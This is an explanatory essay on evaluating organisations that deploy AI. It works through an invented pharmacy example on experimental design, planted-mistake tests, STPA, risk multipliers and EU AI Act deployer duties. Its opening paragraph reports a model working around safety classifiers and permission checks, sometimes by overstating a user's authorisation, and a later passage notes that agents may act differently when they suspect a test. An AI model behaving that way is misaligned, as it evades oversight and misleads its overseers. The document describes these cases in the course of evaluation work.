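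Monitoring real use can fill some of the gap. Anthropic monitors its internal deployments and caught rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. Organisations can also test models on their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks its staff do. None met its standard for employees, although two lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. But an evaluator has to vary the organisation as well as the model to learn what the organisation contributes.

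### Two models in two organisations

Suppose a pharmacy chain that uses AI to check repeat prescriptions is choosing between an older and a newer model, and between two ways of organising the work. In the divided arrangement, one agent summarises the patient's record, a second checks the prescription against the summary, and a pharmacist approves the results in batches. In the whole-case arrangement, one agent and one pharmacist handle each prescription from start to finish, and both have the full record.

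An evaluator puts the same 100 dangerous prescriptions through all four combinations and counts how many the pharmacy stops before a patient could receive the medicine. The evaluator also has each model check the prescriptions alone, with the full records. The results below are invented.

| | Model alone | Divided | Whole-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 93 | 60 | 84 |
| Newer model | 95 | 80 | 88 |

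Let O and N stand for the older and newer models, and D and W for the divided and whole-case arrangements, so that ND is the newer model's score in the divided arrangement. Then:

organisation effect = ½ × [(OW − OD) + (NW − ND)] = ½ × (24 + 8) = 16

model effect = ½ × [(ND − OD) + (NW − OW)] = ½ × (20 + 4) = 12

interaction = (NW − ND) − (OW − OD) = 8 − 24 = −16

Moving to whole-case work stops 16 more dangerous prescriptions in every 100, averaged over the two models (the organisation effect). Buying the newer model stops 12 more in every 100, averaged over the two arrangements (the model effect). These averages differ from the first coefficient in the equation Shen and colleagues fitted, which gave the effect of teamwork on the older model only.

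The interaction is how much the benefit of reorganising changes when the pharmacy switches models. Reorganising gains 24 points with the older model but only 8 with the newer one, so the interaction is −16 points. The negative sign means the two improvements partly replace each other, presumably because the newer model catches some of the prescriptions that reorganising would have caught. In the invented insurance office, the interaction was positive because the new tool and the new organisation depended on each other.

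A negative interaction can arise partly because no combination can stop more than 100 prescriptions out of 100. If the two gains had added up, the best combination would have stopped 60 + 24 + 20 = 104, which is impossible. Comparing percentage falls in failures avoids this problem. Reorganising cuts the older model's failures from 40 to 16, a fall of 60%, and the newer model's from 20 to 12, a fall of 40%. The newer model still benefits less from reorganising, but the contrast is milder than between gains of 24 and 8 points.

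An interaction also doesn't prove that the pharmacy must choose its model and its organisation together. Here the whole-case arrangement is better with either model, and the newer model is better in either arrangement, so the pharmacy could make each choice separately and get both right. Joint optimisation matters most when the best arrangement depends on the model, as it did in Dochkina's experiment. An evaluator should therefore publish all four scores as well as the three effects.

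The column for the model alone connects this design to deployment-level failures. A developer who tested only lone models would see a difference of 2 points between them, but a pharmacy that divided the work would see a difference of 20. With the older model, the divided arrangement misses 40 dangerous prescriptions and the lone model misses 7, so the same model would have stopped at least 33 of the 40 by itself. It would have stopped all 40 if the pharmacist caught the 7 that the lone model misses. The evaluator can find the exact figure by comparing the results prescription by prescription.

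The comparison is fair only if both arrangements get the same resources. If pharmacists spend five minutes on each prescription in one arrangement and 30 seconds in the other, the organisation effect will include the value of the extra time. The arrangements also differ in who has the full record and who answers for the whole case. A third arrangement, with divided roles but the full record for everybody, would help to separate the effects of these two differences. If it scored as well as the whole-case arrangement, the pharmacy could keep its specialised roles and share the records.

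### Why thousands of cases may count as a few hundred

Suppose the pharmacy tests real branches instead of a few agents on a server. Ten branches each handle 200 test prescriptions, for a total of 2,000. At each branch, the same pharmacists check all the prescriptions, under the same manager and with the same queue at the counter. If a careless branch misses one, it will probably miss others, so a second miss there adds less information than a miss at a different branch would.

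Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases per site, and r measures how similar results are within a site. It is 0 if two cases from one site are no more alike than two from different sites, and 1 if every case at a site has the same result. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

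With 200 cases per branch and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 2,000 prescriptions give about as much information as 183 independent ones. If the pharmacy stopped 80% of them, treating all 2,000 as independent would suggest a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way, when the true margin would be about 5.8.

Testing more prescriptions at the same branches would hardly help. Testing 2,000 at each of the ten branches, or 20,000 in total, would raise the effective number only to 198, and with ten branches it can never exceed 200. Spreading the original 2,000 over 40 branches, with 50 at each, would raise it to about 580.

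Testing four combinations of model and organisation is harder. If each branch tries only one, each combination gets two or three branches, equivalent to about 46 prescriptions. The margin for each combination is then about 12 points either way, which would hide many of the differences in the invented table. Even that margin is optimistic, because ten branches are too few to estimate r well.

Each branch could instead try all four combinations in a random order. Comparing a branch with itself removes the effect of differences between branches that don't change over time, such as a busy location. But staff remember what they have learned, so a pharmacist who has spent a month reading full records may keep asking for them after the branch returns to summaries. Penda Health used a different design, randomly assigning clinicians within each clinic, although one clinician's visits are still likely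 to resemble one another.

Agent teams can start each run with no memory of the last arrangement, but repeated runs of one assignment still resemble many cases from one site. Running a news recommender assignment 50 times, as Shen and colleagues did, gives a good estimate of how teams build that recommender and much less information about how they would build payroll software. To generalise, an evaluator needs more assignments from more kinds of company, even if that means fewer runs of each.

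### Planting a mistake and following it

The pharmacy can't tell from a score of 60 where the other 40 prescriptions went wrong. Variance analysis can help by listing possible deviations. An evaluator can test each one by planting it and recording whether anyone notices it, who corrects it, and how long that takes.

The table gives invented results for the divided arrangement, with 50 planted cases of each kind. The prescriptions are for fictional patients, and someone at each branch makes sure no medicine leaves the shop.

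| Planted deviation | Noticed | Corrected | Who usually corrected it | Typical time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a blood thinner, and the new drug makes bleeding more likely | 14 | 12 | Pharmacist | 40 minutes |
| The dose is ten times too high | 48 | 48 | Checking agent | Under a minute |
| The record omits a drug that a hospital started last week, which the attached discharge letter mentions | 30 | 6 | Branch manager | 2 days |

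The pharmacy's checks work well for the wrong dose, which is visible on the prescription, but poorly for the missing blood thinner, because the checking agent has only the summary. Sending that agent the patient's full list of medicines would put the correction close to where the error arises.

The hospital drug needs a different remedy. The agents noticed the problem in 30 of the 50 cases and sent messages to a shared inbox, where a manager dealt with six. Most patients collect their medicine the same afternoon, so a correction after two days is too late anyway. An evaluator who recorded only whether anyone noticed the problem would have scored this part of the pharmacy at 60%, although it protected almost nobody. The pharmacy would do better to make one person responsible for replying within the hour than to buy a model that notices more problems.

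Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a simple test of this kind, with one deviation at one step. In a longer chain, the evaluator can also learn how many steps a mistake passes through before somebody catches it, which affects how much work must be redone.

Such a test also needs harmless cases, since a checker that flagged every prescription would catch every planted mistake. The planted mistakes must be rare, because people who find a serious error every ten minutes will start looking for them and catch more than they would on an ordinary day. If the pharmacy plants one mistake in every 200 prescriptions, it needs 30,000 prescriptions to complete the 150 tests in the table, which may be realistic for a large chain but not for a single shop.

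### Looking for unsafe commands

Safety engineers also find things to test with another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's work. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, including the commands that pass down and the information that comes back. For each command, the analyst asks when it could be unsafe. Somebody might give it when they should not, fail to give it when they should, give it too early or too late, or let it run too long or stop too soon.

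At the pharmacy, one command is the pharmacist's decision to release a medicine. Releasing a dangerous combination is unsafe, and so is holding back insulin from somebody who has run out. The insulin case shows the main difference between the two methods. In variance analysis, the analyst follows the work and looks for faults in it, but the prescription, the summary and the dose may all be correct and the patient still harmed because the queue is too long. STPA leads the analyst directly to this hazard. It would also have been a natural way to anticipate the trouble at the Pittsburgh hospital, where correct orders for sick children came too late.

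Variance analysis requires the analyst to ask what each person knows, how workers see their jobs, and whose performance measure makes it convenient to pass a problem on. An STPA diagram can include a manager who sets a target of 60 prescriptions an hour, but the analyst still has to find out that pharmacists meet the target by not opening the record. An analyst might use both methods, since their lists of hazards will only partly overlap.

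Neither method measures how often anything goes wrong. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) points out that STPA identifies risks but does not evaluate them. Evaluators can use planted cases suggested by either method to estimate some of the failure rates.

### Can one number represent the organisation?

Flehmig and colleagues propose a shorter route, which is to add the organisation to the usual formula for risk. In that formula, risk is a list of possible accidents, each with a likelihood and a set of consequences:

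R = {⟨scenario, likelihood, consequences⟩}

They multiply the list by a term called sociotechnical alignment, or STA:

R = STA × {⟨scenario, likelihood, consequences⟩}

"Alignment" here means how well the AI, its operators and the organisation fit together, and has nothing to do with a behaviour specification. STA can be any number above 0 and up to 2. Values below 1 lower the risk and values above 1 raise it. An assessor would estimate STA from how transparent the technology is, how competent and suitably trusting the operators are, and how good the organisation's safety culture and training are.

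Their example is a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives the control room time to act. Engineers could add one component that monitors the AI and another that checks its input data. The system would probably then score as safer under the usual formula, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions could also make the operators' job harder. If the monitor's output conflicted with the AI's and nobody had explained why that might happen, an operator could lose time deciding which to believe.

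That is a reasonable warning, and it resembles the theory's doubts about adding single-purpose checkers. The formula is much less convincing, because it applies one multiplier to every scenario even though the same change can reduce one risk and increase another. For example, a second check at the pharmacy might halve dangerous drug combinations but double the number of patients who wait too long for insulin.

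The multiplier could also count the same problem twice. If 40 in 100 dangerous prescriptions get through at real branches, that figure already includes the effects of rushed pharmacists and poor training. Multiplying it by 1.5 for bad organisation would give 60, when the true figure is 40. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary formula can include these influences implicitly, and that assessors may then overlook them. The upper limit of 2 is also hard to justify, since a badly run workplace could triple a risk.

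Nobody has validated the STA term. Flehmig and colleagues did not calculate it for either version of the hydrogen system, and they say their example is not a formal validation. They also leave open how to measure and weight its three parts. For now, STA is more useful as a reminder to ask about operators and training than as a quantity.

### Rating an institution before it starts

Legara and colleagues take a more cautious approach in a framework called Institutional Alignment Readiness. It asks whether a particular institution is ready to use a particular AI system at a particular scale, and covers five areas:

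- whether approvals, training and timetables fit the way the institution works
- whether it can obtain and share representative data
- whether it has qualified people with the authority to overrule the system
- whether it can pay for maintenance after the pilot
- whether it has settled the legal questions, such as consent and how people can challenge a result

The framework leads to a decision rather than a score. An institution may be unready, or it may be ready for internal checks only, a limited pilot or wider use. Some gaps, such as not knowing whether it is legal to share the data, should stop the project. A shortage of trained operators might only limit it to a pilot. Legara and colleagues recommend that technical staff, compliance experts, front-line workers and an outside reviewer carry out the assessment together, and repeat it before each expansion.

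Its designers say that this framework has not been formally validated either. They derived its five areas from the two school projects they use to illustrate them, so the framework's fit with those projects does not test it. They were also working for an AI research centre in the Philippine education department. To test the framework, independent teams could rate several institutions before deployment, and researchers could then check whether institutions with more gaps had more failures. They could also check whether two teams give the same institution the same rating.

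Even a validated rating would describe an institution's conditions rather than its results. The electricity company could truthfully have reported that it kept an up-to-date register, that customer service could share it, and that a qualified manager could reject any program, yet a planner could still have left the register off a ticket. A rating can reveal that an institution lacks something it needs. Evaluators can test whether it uses what it has by planting an omission.

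### When a good result stops being reliable

An organisation that passes a test may still fail in practice, because a simulated workplace leaves things out. A pharmacist who checks fictional prescriptions in a laboratory has no customers waiting and no colleague on sick leave. Simulated people can mislead too, as the simulated patients did in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested.

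An evaluator can check whether the simulation reproduces a failure that has already happened. If real branches often overlook drugs that a hospital has just prescribed and the simulated branch never does, the evaluator has left out something important. Failing this check is a good reason not to trust the simulation, though passing it doesn't guarantee that the simulation will predict new failures correctly.

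Organisations also change after the test. The pharmacy might install a new model in March, lose an experienced manager in May and raise its hourly target in June. Each change looks too small to justify repeating the whole evaluation, and staff will also adapt the procedures to suit themselves, as the units in Snook's account of the helicopter accident did. The pharmacy could decide in advance which changes require a new test, such as a different model, wider permissions or a workload above a set limit. It could also plant 20 mistakes a month and track how many are caught. It would then notice if the share caught collapsed, but not if it fell from 80% to 70%, because that is a difference of only two mistakes.

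The hardest obstacle may be a shortage of shared data. The developer may have records of what its model wrote, but it often can't find out whether the patient received the right medicine. The pharmacy can find that out, but it can't tell whether the same mistake has occurred at 50 other companies. Combining their data would involve medical records and trade secrets. Companies with embarrassing results also have little reason to publish them, so the deployments that outsiders can study may be better than average.

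Finally, people will adapt to any measure that affects them. If the chain ranks its branches by the share of planted mistakes they catch, staff will learn that fictional patients have no history at the shop, and will warn one another when a test seems to be under way. The chain can make gaming less attractive by using the results to improve the work rather than to set pay. It can also audit a random sample of real prescriptions. If branches catch more planted mistakes over time but the audit finds as many real ones as before, staff have probably learned to recognise the test.

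### What European law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties on the companies that use AI ("deployers") as well as on those that develop it ("providers"). The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

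The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out these duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident immediately and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

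These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers.

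Deployers must already take measures to help their staff understand the AI they work with. White & Case explain that the amendment weakened this requirement, because deployers previously had to ensure that staff reached a sufficient level of AI literacy.

A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and are still developing the rest.

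Some deployers will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, these include public institutions, private organisations that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about credit, life insurance and health insurance.

These rules cover more of the deployment than a test of the model does, especially because they require that overseers have authority and support. A company could still comply on paper while doing very little. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends that they be able to say who the reviewer is, what the reviewer may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a problem goes next, and what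 happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Planted mistakes would produce that last kind of record, but Article 26 does not require deployers to test whether their overseers catch anything. The only logs it requires deployers to keep are those the AI system generates automatically. At a branch of the pharmacy, these logs might include the agent's message about the hospital drug but not show that nobody opened the inbox.
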